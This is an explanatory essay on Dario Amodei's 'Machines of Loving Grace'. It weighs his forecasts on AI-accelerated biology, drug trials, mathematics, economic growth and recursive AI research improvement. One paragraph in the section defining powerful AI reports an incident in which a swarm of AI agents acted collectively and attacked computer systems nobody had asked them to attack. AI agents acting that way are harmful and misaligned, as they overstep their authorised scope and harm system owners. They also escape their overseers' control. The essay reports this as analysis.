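# Could Advanced AI Speed Economic Growth and Strengthen Democracy? The Argument of "Machines of Loving Grace" and the Objections to It

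## What the essay claims and on what conditions

*Machines of Loving Grace* is a long essay about the good that advanced artificial intelligence could do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published it in October 2024. It covers five areas: biology and physical health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. Its best-known claim is that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century". He also hopes for unprecedented growth in poor countries and, much less confidently, for a revival of democracy.

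Arena Magazine's *life liberty and superintelligence* counts the essay among the most sophisticated and concrete accounts of what it would mean for AI to go well. It also raises the question of what a country would have to do to get these benefits on Amodei's timescale. The essay mostly leaves this question open.

Before working in AI, Amodei earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton and did postdoctoral research at Stanford's medical school, according to *Dario Amodei's Vision*, a post on the e-Discovery Team blog. He was vice president of research at OpenAI until he and his sister Daniela left to co-found Anthropic in 2021. Lawfare attributes the departure to his fear that OpenAI took the dangers of AI too lightly. Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused companies among those building it.

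He is also an interested party. Anthropic sells the Claude models, and a Bloomberg Originals film of June 2026 is titled *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*. Forecasts of enormous benefits from AI are good for such a company, and so are policies that help AI developers in democracies scale quickly. Amodei recognized part of this problem when he explained that he had seldom written about the benefits because AI companies that do so can sound like propagandists. His confidence is therefore poor evidence for the forecasts, though they may still be right.

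### The conditions

The essay describes what might happen "if everything goes right". Amodei assumes that powerful AI arrives reasonably soon, leaving aside whether and when it will, and asks what could happen in the 5 to 10 years after its arrival. He also assumes that the AI is aligned, meaning roughly that it pursues what people want and respects their limits. If it isn't, he writes, we are "back to talking about risks". He expects all of the good outcomes to require a great deal of human effort.

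A response in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge identified the first two assumptions, that people solve the risks and that powerful AI gets built, and noted that Amodei does not describe the steps from existing systems to powerful AI. Its writer accepted both assumptions for the sake of argument and then agreed with most of the predictions. That is a fair way to read the essay, as long as any estimate of the overall probability includes the assumptions. To use invented numbers, if a reader gives powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving soon and safely, and the compressed century a 60% chance if it does, the overall chance is 30%. Evidence about laboratories and clinical trials is relevant only to the 60% estimate.

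Amodei turned to the risks in a companion essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he described the earlier essay as the dream of a civilisation in which "the risks had been addressed". By September 2026 he was calling on AI companies to slow down so that work on those risks could catch up.

### What counts as powerful AI

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to "artificial general intelligence", which he finds imprecise and too associated with science fiction. He defines powerful AI by six properties, and the AI models sold to the public in December 2026 have some of them.

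Powerful AI, as the essay defines it, is first of all smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. Public models now do a good part of this. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports that its newest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. It also took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting the proof so that a computer can check every step. The headline of TechRadar's *'It feels like working with another staff-level engineer'* also mentions an operating system built from scratch. The evidence on writing is thinner. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who tests new models and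 writes about them, describes getting a ten-page rhyming poem about a haircut in which every word begins with "s". The poem is impressive, but it is far from a great novel. Public models therefore meet the essay's description on hard software and open research problems, but not yet across "most relevant fields".

The next property of powerful AI is that it has every interface available to a person working remotely (text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet) and uses them all more skilfully than the most capable humans. Public models can operate computers and search the internet, but their abilities are uneven. The Claude model that Mollick tried in June 2026 could not generate images, so it drew the artwork for his games using only mathematics. No public model beats the best humans at everything a remote worker does. Powerful AI also needs no body, provided it can control robots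 and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory it could design such equipment itself. Public models partly meet this condition. Anthropic lists three working electronic devices designed from scratch and "substantial progress" on robotics tests.

The essay's definition of powerful AI also includes working independently on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, as a good employee would, and asking for clarification when necessary. Mollick saw the June model work for up to a dozen hours on specifications several pages long, and the Fermat project took a little over a day. Public models can therefore work independently for hours and, on suitable tasks, about a day, but neither example comes near several weeks.

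The last two properties are that the computers that trained the model can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and that the copies can work separately or together as colleagues do. Models already worked at this speed in 2024, when by Amodei's estimate they read a page in a couple of seconds and wrote one in about twenty. The number of copies depends on chips, and he expected large enough clusters by about 2027. The most striking case of teamwork is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of AI agents acted as a devoted collective and attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The incident suggests that agents can cooperate, but it leaves open whether they would do so as reliable employees would.

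Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing biomedical or security research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Ordinary users therefore get a more restricted model in biology, the field where the essay predicts the most progress.

By Amodei's own account, powerful AI did not exist in mid-2026. In 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026. In January 2026 he wrote that it could be one to two years away, and in June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that it was likely if existing trends held for "a year or two longer". His earliest date has slipped a little, while his confidence has grown. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", wording that counts from the present and no longer from the arrival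 of powerful AI.

### Forecasts and goals

Amodei calls all his numbers guesses, but only some of them are predictions. These include the compressed 21st century and the claim that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI.

Other numbers are targets. Amodei suggests as "a good goal" that poor countries should by then be healthier than rich countries are today. He calls 20% annual growth in the developing world a "dream scenario", with ten percentage points coming from better economic decisions made with AI's help and ten from the natural spread of new technology. He says this will not happen by default. Because the 20% is not a forecast, slower growth would not make it a failed prediction. The essay contains no growth forecast for rich countries or for the world as a whole.

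### Growth, productivity and the labour share

The growth rate is the percentage by which output or income rises in a year. The usual measure of a country's output is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces. For the world it is gross world product, which Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, defines as the number of people multiplied by their average income. Total output can therefore grow with the population without anybody becoming richer, so living standards depend on growth per person.

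Doubling time is how long income takes to double at a steady growth rate. For a yearly rate g, written as a decimal, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + g). Income growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, at 10% in about 7, and at 20% in under 4. Over a decade, 3% growth raises income by about a third, while 20% growth multiplies it by about six.

Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Economists often write output as Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a), where A is total factor productivity, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. If a country produces 2% more with the same workers and machines, A has risen by 2%. Better science raises growth mainly by raising A.

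The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. If markets are competitive, it equals 1 − a in the formula above, however much A rises. Full automation would change this, because machines could then replace workers. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed models of that case and found that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate and lower the labour share.

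### The argument in seven premises

Amodei's case for growth and democracy can be divided into seven premises, though he does not number them. He becomes less confident as he moves from science to economics and politics. His reason is that inventing a technology depends heavily on intelligence, whereas economies and governments depend on what people will accept. His background may also play a part, since he has worked professionally in biology and neuroscience but calls himself "an informed amateur" in economic development.

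1. AI greatly speeds up science. Amodei is most confident here. He guesses that powerful AI could make major biological discoveries arrive at least ten times as fast. He doubts that it could fit a century of progress into a single year, because experiments take time.

2. Faster science and automation raise economic growth. He is less sure that AI can deliver growth than that it can invent technologies. For rich countries he barely argues the point. A footnote says only that productivity gains could be much larger than an extra half or one percentage point a year, which would already transform the finances of American public pensions and health care.

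3. The economy takes AI up quickly. This is closer to an assumption than a conclusion. Amodei points out that effective medicines and mobile phones spread widely, and concedes that regulation and fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. He suspects that individual refusal to use AI will fade over time.

4. Poor countries share in the gains. He is "optimistic" about medicine and "hopeful, though not confident" about growth. Corruption and weak institutions worry him, and he does not expect poor countries to catch up fully in the first few years.

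5. People within each country share in them too. In rich countries he expects falling prices and public demand to spread new treatments widely. Income is harder. For a while, he argues, comparative advantage will keep people employed: even a less able worker gains by specialising where the disadvantage is smallest. In the long run he expects AI to become so capable and so cheap that this no longer holds, and he has no settled proposal for what should replace the present economy.

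6. Prosperity, free information and better institutions favour democracy. Amodei admits that he sees "no strong reason" to think AI structurally favours democracy or peace, and he notes that it will probably improve propaganda and surveillance. He calls his ideas for fairer courts and better public services "somewhat vague" and possibly "unrealistically utopian".

7. Democracies hold the lead in AI. This is something Amodei wants governments to bring about, and he makes no prediction that they will. Under what he calls the "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would gain an advantage in AI and share its benefits with countries that support the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. He thinks this will be very difficult, and he writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

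Amodei's optimism about the sixth premise depends on the seventh. He thinks AI may come to favour democracy everywhere, but only if democracies control the most powerful systems. If they lose that lead, most of his political case fails. His medical forecast needs neither premise, so a reader can accept what the essay says about disease and reject what it says about democracy. The reverse is harder, because he expects better health, education and prosperity to help democracy spread.

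## How much faster intelligence alone can make science

Amodei is most confident in his first premise, that powerful AI would greatly speed up science. To estimate by how much, he borrows the economic concept of marginal returns. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so if it has run out of planes, more pilots hardly help. In other words, the marginal return to pilots is close to zero. Amodei suggests asking about the marginal return to intelligence, which is how much faster or better a task gets done with more intelligence when everything else stays fixed.

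He uses the idea to explain why he expects the truth to lie between two views he thinks are wrong, and to differ from task to task. On one view, a superior intelligence builds on itself and transforms the world within days. On the other, missing data and social obstacles already limit progress, so even better-than-human intelligence would add very little.

### Five limits

Amodei lists five factors that can slow even a brilliant researcher. One is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, the biology writer Niko McCarty notes that the bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes and human cells about once a day, and that putting a new piece of DNA into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, takes up to a week.

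A lack of data can also limit how much intelligence helps. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by building a bigger particle accelerator sooner.

Some complex systems are chaotic, and nobody can predict them far ahead. A small error δ₀ in the starting measurement grows roughly as δ₀ × e^(λt), where t is time and λ measures how fast errors grow. If Δ is the largest error we can tolerate, the forecast stays useful until t = ln(Δ/δ₀)/λ. Because of the logarithm, even enormous gains in precision lengthen the forecast only a little. If errors grow tenfold every week, measuring a million times more precisely adds only six weeks.

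The other two factors are human constraints and the laws of physics. Human constraints include legal requirements for clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. An aligned AI would respect these constraints even where they are inefficient. Physical laws set fixed limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time. It might invent laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals, build instruments that supply the missing data, or help improve the clinical trial system. He considers only the physical laws absolute. He thinks AI will probably also improve AI itself, but that the other limits will reduce the effect on science.

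Some commenters on the forum LessWrong think Amodei underestimates how much AI could speed up science, because he seems to assume it will stay only a bit smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. One asked how anybody could be confident that there is no way around a given bottleneck, when AI could put more intellectual labour into it than civilisation has ever spent on any topic. Another suggested that human-like robots alone could make experiments at least ten times faster than having AI work through people. A commenter who works at Anthropic put the chance at 30–40% that far more radical technology, such as nanotechnology and structures that capture a star's energy, would arrive within the period the essay covers. These are fair points about engineering, but they have less force in medicine, because using robots in place of technicians would not make a patient's disease progress faster.

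### The case for a tenfold speed-up in biology

Many biologists have long been sceptical that AI can do much for their field. A common complaint is that AI may analyse data better but cannot produce more of it or improve its quality. Amodei answers that he means a virtual biologist that does everything human biologists do. It would choose experiments, run them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invent new methods of measurement.

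1. A few discoveries drive most progress. He guesses that biology produces about one major discovery a year, and that together these "arguably" account for more than half of all progress. Most are tools. They include genome sequencing, the gene-editing method CRISPR, mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack a disease.
2. These discoveries reflect skill more than luck. The same few researchers often make several of them, frequently on small projects that nobody thought promising. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general.
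3. Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so researchers can work on them in parallel.
4. A large supply of talented, creative researchers could therefore raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. Amodei thinks that "everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows".

Amodei offers no measurement to support his estimate of one discovery a year or the share of progress he credits to these discoveries. Repeated success may reflect skill, but successful researchers also attract the best laboratories, students and funding, and a list of successes leaves out equally clever people whose ideas failed. The CRISPR example is better evidence because the crucial fact had been in the literature for decades, and an AI that had read everything might well have seen the connection sooner.

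McCarty agrees that tools matter, but thinks they ultimately come from a deeper understanding of cells, which biologists can get only through faster experiments and better measurements. Nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli* without trying it. When scientists deleted an important gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the rest appeared normal. He also quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. A more intelligent investigator might have suspected the gasket earlier, but someone or something would still have had to notice the oily residue in the dish.

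If McCarty is right, discovery and experiment are harder to separate than Amodei's argument suggests. A tenfold increase would then require much more laboratory work as well as better ideas. McCarty thinks laboratories could do more, for example with faster-growing bacteria and cheaper DNA. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 a base (one "letter") in 2000 to about $0.10, but it has not fallen since 2020.

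### Why a century in ten years but not in one

A tenfold increase in the rate of scientific discovery would produce what Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century." Oddly, he doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year but is open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10, which would require an average of at least 100 years of progress per year.

Suppose an advance needs k experiments, each of which depends on the one before and lasts at least L years. The advance will take at least k × L years, however many other projects run alongside it. Five one-year experiments in a row take at least five years, so they could fit into a decade but not a year. Adding researchers lets almost any number of projects run at once, but it shortens a chain of dependent experiments only if they find a way to use fewer steps. Amodei thinks AI would reduce the number of steps somewhat, by designing better experiments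 and learning more from each.

Amodei derives several specific guesses from the compressed century: prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, prevention of Alzheimer's, a doubling of the human lifespan to 150, and reductions of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths. The cancer guess goes further than his own rule supports. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% fall would take almost 150 years. The lifespan guess relies partly on a loose comparison with the twentieth century, when life expectancy nearly doubled. As he acknowledges, that happened mostly because fewer children died, which has little to do with slowing ageing.

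### Testing takes longer than discovery

Suppose a drug takes two years to discover and eight to test. If AI makes discovery 100 times faster, discovery takes about a week, but the drug still takes slightly more than eight years to reach patients, down from ten. More generally, if discovery takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/s). With p = 0.2 and s = 100, the factor is about 1.25, and even instant discovery would not raise it noticeably.

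The problem gets worse if researchers need several attempts, each building on the last. With one-year trials, three rounds take about three years. In June 2026 Amodei said a drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to pass through the American or European regulatory pipeline. At that pace, three rounds would take 21 to 24 years. Three rounds fit into his decade only if each takes no more than about three years and four months.

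Parallel work alone cannot solve this. If AI produced ten times as many good drug candidates tomorrow and trials stayed as they are, patients would notice little for seven or eight years, then get a great many new drugs at once. For the forecast to hold, trials must become much shorter, not only more numerous.

Amodei answered in 2024 that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. The mRNA vaccines against COVID worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months, though he thinks two would have been possible. If a typical drug took about a year from start to finish and needed only a few tries, his decade would be long enough.

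Statistics support part of this answer. A standard trial comparing two groups needs roughly 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. That is about 400 patients per group for a weak drug with d = 0.2, and about 25 for a strong one with d = 0.8.

A large effect doesn't reduce the number of patients needed to test a drug's safety. If none of 25 treated patients suffers a serious side effect, the true rate could still be about one in ten. To rule out a harm that affects one patient in 1,000, researchers need to treat about 3,000 people. A large effect doesn't shorten the wait for slow outcomes either. Researchers can show that a drug prevents Alzheimer's only once untreated people have fallen ill. The timing of the COVID vaccine trials was also unusually lucky, because the virus was spreading so fast that researchers quickly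 recorded enough infections.

### Will trials get shorter?

The history of drug research is one reason to doubt that AI will speed up medicine as much as Amodei expects. Drug research became less productive per dollar for decades after 1950, a trend called Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Its tools improved enormously over part of the same period. McCarty notes that the price of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. If medical progress depended mostly on better tools, drugs should have become cheaper to develop. Amodei can reply that earlier tools improved single steps, whereas powerful AI would take over most of the research process. That may be true, but then past progress in tools is a poor guide to what AI will do for patients.

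Tests in cells and animals are also unreliable guides to how a drug will work in people. Drugs go through three main phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dosage in 20 to 100 people, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 compares it with the alternatives in 300 to 3,000. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* cites figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) showing that about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% of those pass phase 2, and 25–30% of those pass phase 3. Only 6–7% of the drugs that enter human trials therefore pass all three phases, even though all of them had looked promising in the laboratory. If AI doubled the success rate in phase 2, about twice as many of the drugs entering human trials would pass all three phases, although phase 3 would have to test twice as many. That would probably help patients more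 than much faster discovery would.

Trials also need patients, doctors and hospitals. Testing ten times as many drug candidates would take about ten times as many of each, unless each trial were smaller. In *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), the investor Bijan Salehizadeh fears that AI will help mainly with easier jobs, such as statistics and writing documents for the FDA. He says the hard part is enrolling patients and monitoring data at hundreds or thousands of sites around the world. Another investor, Robert Nelsen, expects AI to disrupt the industry fundamentally, but only with more biological data and regulatory reform.

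Amodei now puts more weight on reform himself. In 2024 he thought that trials, though still too slow, were compatible with radical change in a decade. In June 2026 he wrote that without reforms AI would "simply jam or overload this system". His proposals would let regulators accept AI methods in place of some tests:

- computer models of how a drug acts on the body and how the body processes it;
- predictions of toxicity, to avoid testing on several animal species;
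- better choice of doses, so that trials need to try fewer of them;
- analysis of large datasets to validate biomarkers, which are measurable signs of disease;
- synthetic control arms, which use existing data in place of some untreated patients;
- surrogate endpoints, which are early signs, such as a change in the blood, that stand in for slow outcomes.

He also wants faster approval for treatments that unexpectedly work very well. He asks agencies to decide now what evidence would be good enough to accept the AI methods, not to accept them before they work. This is sensible, and little would be lost if the methods disappointed.

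The proposals would save very different amounts of time. Toxicity predictions mostly shorten the work before human trials. Surrogate endpoints could save years, which is why Amodei singles them out for ageing and diseases of the nervous system. But researchers first have to show that the early sign predicts the later outcome, and for a new kind of treatment that may require the long trial that the surrogate was meant to replace. Reform could therefore speed up the second and third drugs of a new type more than the first.

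### Mathematics since 2025

Mathematics shows what happens when most of the five limits are absent. It needs no cells, patients or new measurements, so Amodei's framework predicts unusually high returns to intelligence there, and recent results fit that prediction. In mid-2025 the big news was that AI had matched the best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that on 20 November 2026 the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. It adds that within a few months, AI systems or people relying heavily on them solved dozens of open problems.

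In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in one day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that 42% of the results came with a complete proof that a computer could check. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was doing more than searching for exceptions. The paper estimates very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

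These results lend some support to Amodei's claim about biology. Many discoveries could evidently be made by someone able to combine existing ideas, much as he believes was true of CRISPR. But the results have yet to bring benefits outside mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he is confident that some will follow once people understand the new ideas.

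Counting discoveries can also exaggerate progress. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concludes that mathematics has probably sped up but that the value of the extra work is hard to measure. In computer security, where counting is easier, the number of known software flaws has grown much faster than the number that attackers actually exploit, and the more severe categories have generally grown more slowly. In medicine, the number of drug candidates could similarly grow much faster than the number of drugs that help people.

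### Proteins and medicines since 2025

Protein design falls between mathematics and medicine in how quickly ideas can be tested, because a laboratory can test a design fairly quickly. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to stick to five target proteins, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) stuck to their targets, with at least one success for every target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%.

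The models did better at altering existing proteins. Of 182 redesigned sequences for nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, 70% still bound their targets, as did 66% of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies. This is impressive for models not built specifically for biology. But binding a target is an early step in developing a drug, and the tests did not show that any of the proteins would treat a disease or be safe to take.

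The results of the computer tests looked better. On a benchmark called MotifBench, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion. But OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* says that computer-only tests of protein models are often of limited value, because it is unclear whether better scores mean more useful proteins.

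Results in patients are more modest still. As of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval. The closest was zasocitinib, with an FDA decision expected in early 2027. Even its status as an AI drug is disputed, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that AI drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1, but that the advantage may not last. One candidate, for the nerve disease ALS, did not get past an early trial. Primack and Rychlewski describe a paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited" and finds that AI drugs get stuck in phase 2, as conventional drugs do. Investors have put more than $40 billion into the field this decade.

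A more encouraging example comes from Moderna and Merck, which use AI to choose targets in each cancer patient's tumour. The companies have announced that a phase 3 trial met its goals for keeping the cancer from returning or spreading. Primack and Rychlewski point out that AI guides decisions about individual patients here, a much more limited role than developing entire drugs.

The pattern so far suggests that AI is better at designing molecules that people can tolerate than at choosing the right target in the body. It is weaker evidence about powerful AI, because drugs now in late trials came from tools that are several years old. At the usual pace, a protein designed in November 2026 would win approval around 2034, so the lack of approved drugs is weak evidence against Amodei's forecast. Still, years of better discovery tools have not yet removed the bottleneck in phase 2.

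### Does success at checkable problems carry over?

The success rates in these fields are similar, but the consequences of failure differ. OpenAI's model produced results for about 9% of the mathematical problems it tried, 11% of the GPT-6.2 binder designs worked, and 6–7% of drugs get through all three phases of trials. A failed proof wastes some computing time, and a checker can reject it automatically, while a failed protein takes a laboratory test to rule out. A failed drug can waste years of work and may harm patients. Bilodeau cites a figure of $2.6 billion and up to 15 years for developing a drug. AI can therefore be useful in mathematics even if it is wrong nine times out of ten, but in medicine it has to be right much more often or find out much earlier that it is wrong.

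A "virtual cell", a computer model that accurately predicts how living cells behave, would bring biology closer to mathematics, and researchers could discard bad ideas without testing them in a laboratory. McCarty writes that more than a hundred scientists are working on such models, but that they need far better experimental data first. Stanford's *Biotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2026) agrees that there are no AI models of cells comparable to those of proteins, and adds that existing ways of measuring cells may not be good enough. AlphaFold, the protein-structure model that Amodei offers as proof of what AI can do, was trained on structures that biologists had spent decades working out.

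Some of the success should still carry over, because reading the literature, proposing explanations and designing molecules are already done largely on computers. A tenfold increase in promising ideas from those tasks seems plausible to me.

How soon patients benefit will vary by disease. It could be quick for infections, where researchers can show within months that a good treatment works. Ageing is the hardest case. Amodei concedes in a footnote that even if people did double the human lifespan within the decade he discusses, they might not know it yet.

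## Explosive growth and the tasks that hold it back

Amodei's second premise is that faster science and automation would make economies grow much faster. The extreme form of this idea is explosive growth, in which world output grows about ten times as fast as it does today. Economists usually set the threshold at 30% a year, which would double the world economy about every 2.6 years.

Output can rise a lot without explosive growth. Suppose AI makes every worker 50% more productive over ten years and then stops improving. Growth would be about four percentage points higher during that decade and would then return to its old rate, though people would stay richer. Catch-up growth, which Amodei's "dream scenario" for poor countries partly relied on, also ends once a poorer country has adopted the methods that richer countries already use. For the whole world to grow at 30%, the richest countries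 would also have to speed up, and they could not do so by copying richer countries.

In 2026 Amodei gave more general figures. His January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, as quoted by the investment site LongPort, raises the prospect of a "10-20% sustained annual GDP growth rate". Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* says Amodei finds this rate plausible once AI meaningfully speeds up science. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, by the economists Moll and Imas (2026), cites a slightly lower figure of 10–15% from a February *New York Times* piece. Both ranges are below the usual threshold for explosive growth.

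Moll and Imas recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years requires growth of 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6%, which is within Amodei's range, would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Moll and Imas think 4–5% is a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and they regard even that as massive.

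### What changes when machines replace workers

In the growth formula introduced earlier, output depends on technology, capital and labour. If the number of workers stays the same, each added machine raises output by less than the one before. With a weight of one third on capital, doubling the machines raises output by only 26%, while the cost of maintaining them doubles. Lasting growth in income per person therefore has to come from better technology.

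Economists often write the growth rate of technology as g = δ × R^λ / A^β, where R is research effort, A is the level of technology and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. A positive β means ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) quotes an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years. The country must therefore double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

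For most of history, economic growth sped up. Open Philanthropy explains that over the last 10,000 years higher output led to larger populations, which produced more output and more ideas. This loop broke in the late nineteenth century because populations stopped growing in step with output. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for about 150 years.

Machines that could do all human work would restore the loop. People would invest some of the output in more machines and AI systems, which would act as additional workers and produce more output. In the simplest version, output no longer depends on human labour. It is Y = A × K, where K is capital and A is the output from each unit of capital, so doubling capital doubles output. The growth rate is then the share of output that people invest, multiplied by A, minus the share of capital that wears out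 each year.

That alone does not guarantee an explosion. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that people invest 20% of output, that capital is worth about 2.5 years of output (so each unit produces about 0.40 units a year), and that 5% of it wears out each year. The simple formula then gives 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or growth of 3% a year. If better technology doubled the output from each unit of capital, growth would be 11%. If people also invested 40% of output, it would be 27%. For growth to explode, machines have to be productive as well as able to replace workers, and people have to keep building them.

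Research makes machines more productive, and machines could do the research too. Research effort would then grow with the economy instead of with the number of scientists. Trammell and Korinek conclude that this would make growth faster than automating production alone could.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments on both sides and found that standard models consistently predict explosive growth if AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks. This can happen even if ideas keep getting harder to find. If doubling capital, including AI workers, multiplies output by 2^α directly and by a further 2^r through extra research, then output more than doubles when α + r is greater than 1. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, Erdil and Besiroglu took r = 0.32 from Bloom's work, so α only has to exceed 0.68.

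The foundation disputes that r would stay at 0.32, and expects it to fall towards zero unless a major breakthrough occurs. It compares AI workers with guest workers in Qatar, who are so numerous that one more adds very little. The comparison is imperfect, because in Erdil and Besiroglu's argument machines, factories and researchers all multiply together, whereas Qatar mainly adds workers. But some inputs, such as land and minerals, cannot multiply. The more important those inputs are, the lower α is.

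### The feedback from AI to AI research

The loop could start with research on AI itself. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The paper concludes from preliminary evidence that automating this research could compress years of AI progress into months or less.

Whether that happens depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than the problems get harder. Their research runs on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the amount of research AI software does with each unit. For progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, each doubling of total research effort must more than double effective compute.

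Suppose AI systems have done 100 units of research, and another 100 units would double their effective compute. Doubling total research again would take 200 units, but the systems would work twice as fast, so it would take the same time as the first doubling. If the first doubling raised effective compute only 1.6-fold, the second would take 25% longer and progress would slow down. If it raised effective compute 2.5-fold, the second would take 20% less time and progress would accelerate.

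*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows that AI must both do more research with each unit of compute (efficiency) and become able to do a larger share of research tasks (capability). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do become the bottleneck, and if only capability improves, the same compute is spread thinly over more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of research brings 1.07 doublings in efficiency and 3.45 in what capability allows. Both estimates are above the threshold of 1, but their 95% ranges are wide, from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerated, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

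Even past the threshold, growth might speed up only gradually. At 1.07, each doubling of research takes only about 5% less time than the one before. After ten doublings, a thousandfold increase in total research, a doubling would still take about 62% as long as it did at the start. For a while, such an "explosion" could be hard to distinguish from the fast progress of recent years. At a value of 2, by contrast, each doubling would take half as long as the last.

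A second estimate is below the threshold. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that, to meet the threshold, a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that a one-point rise has made research about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared, but that the effect has been growing recently.

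Both estimates rely on limited data. Tadepalli notes that AI companies, including OpenAI, report faster internal research but publish different statistics, and that it is unclear which statistics would best help forecast an acceleration. His model leaves out the computing power needed to train models and to run experiments, both of which are possible bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues add data and human judgement as possible bottlenecks. They also point out that AI could become much better at improving AI benchmark scores without becoming much better at economically valuable work.

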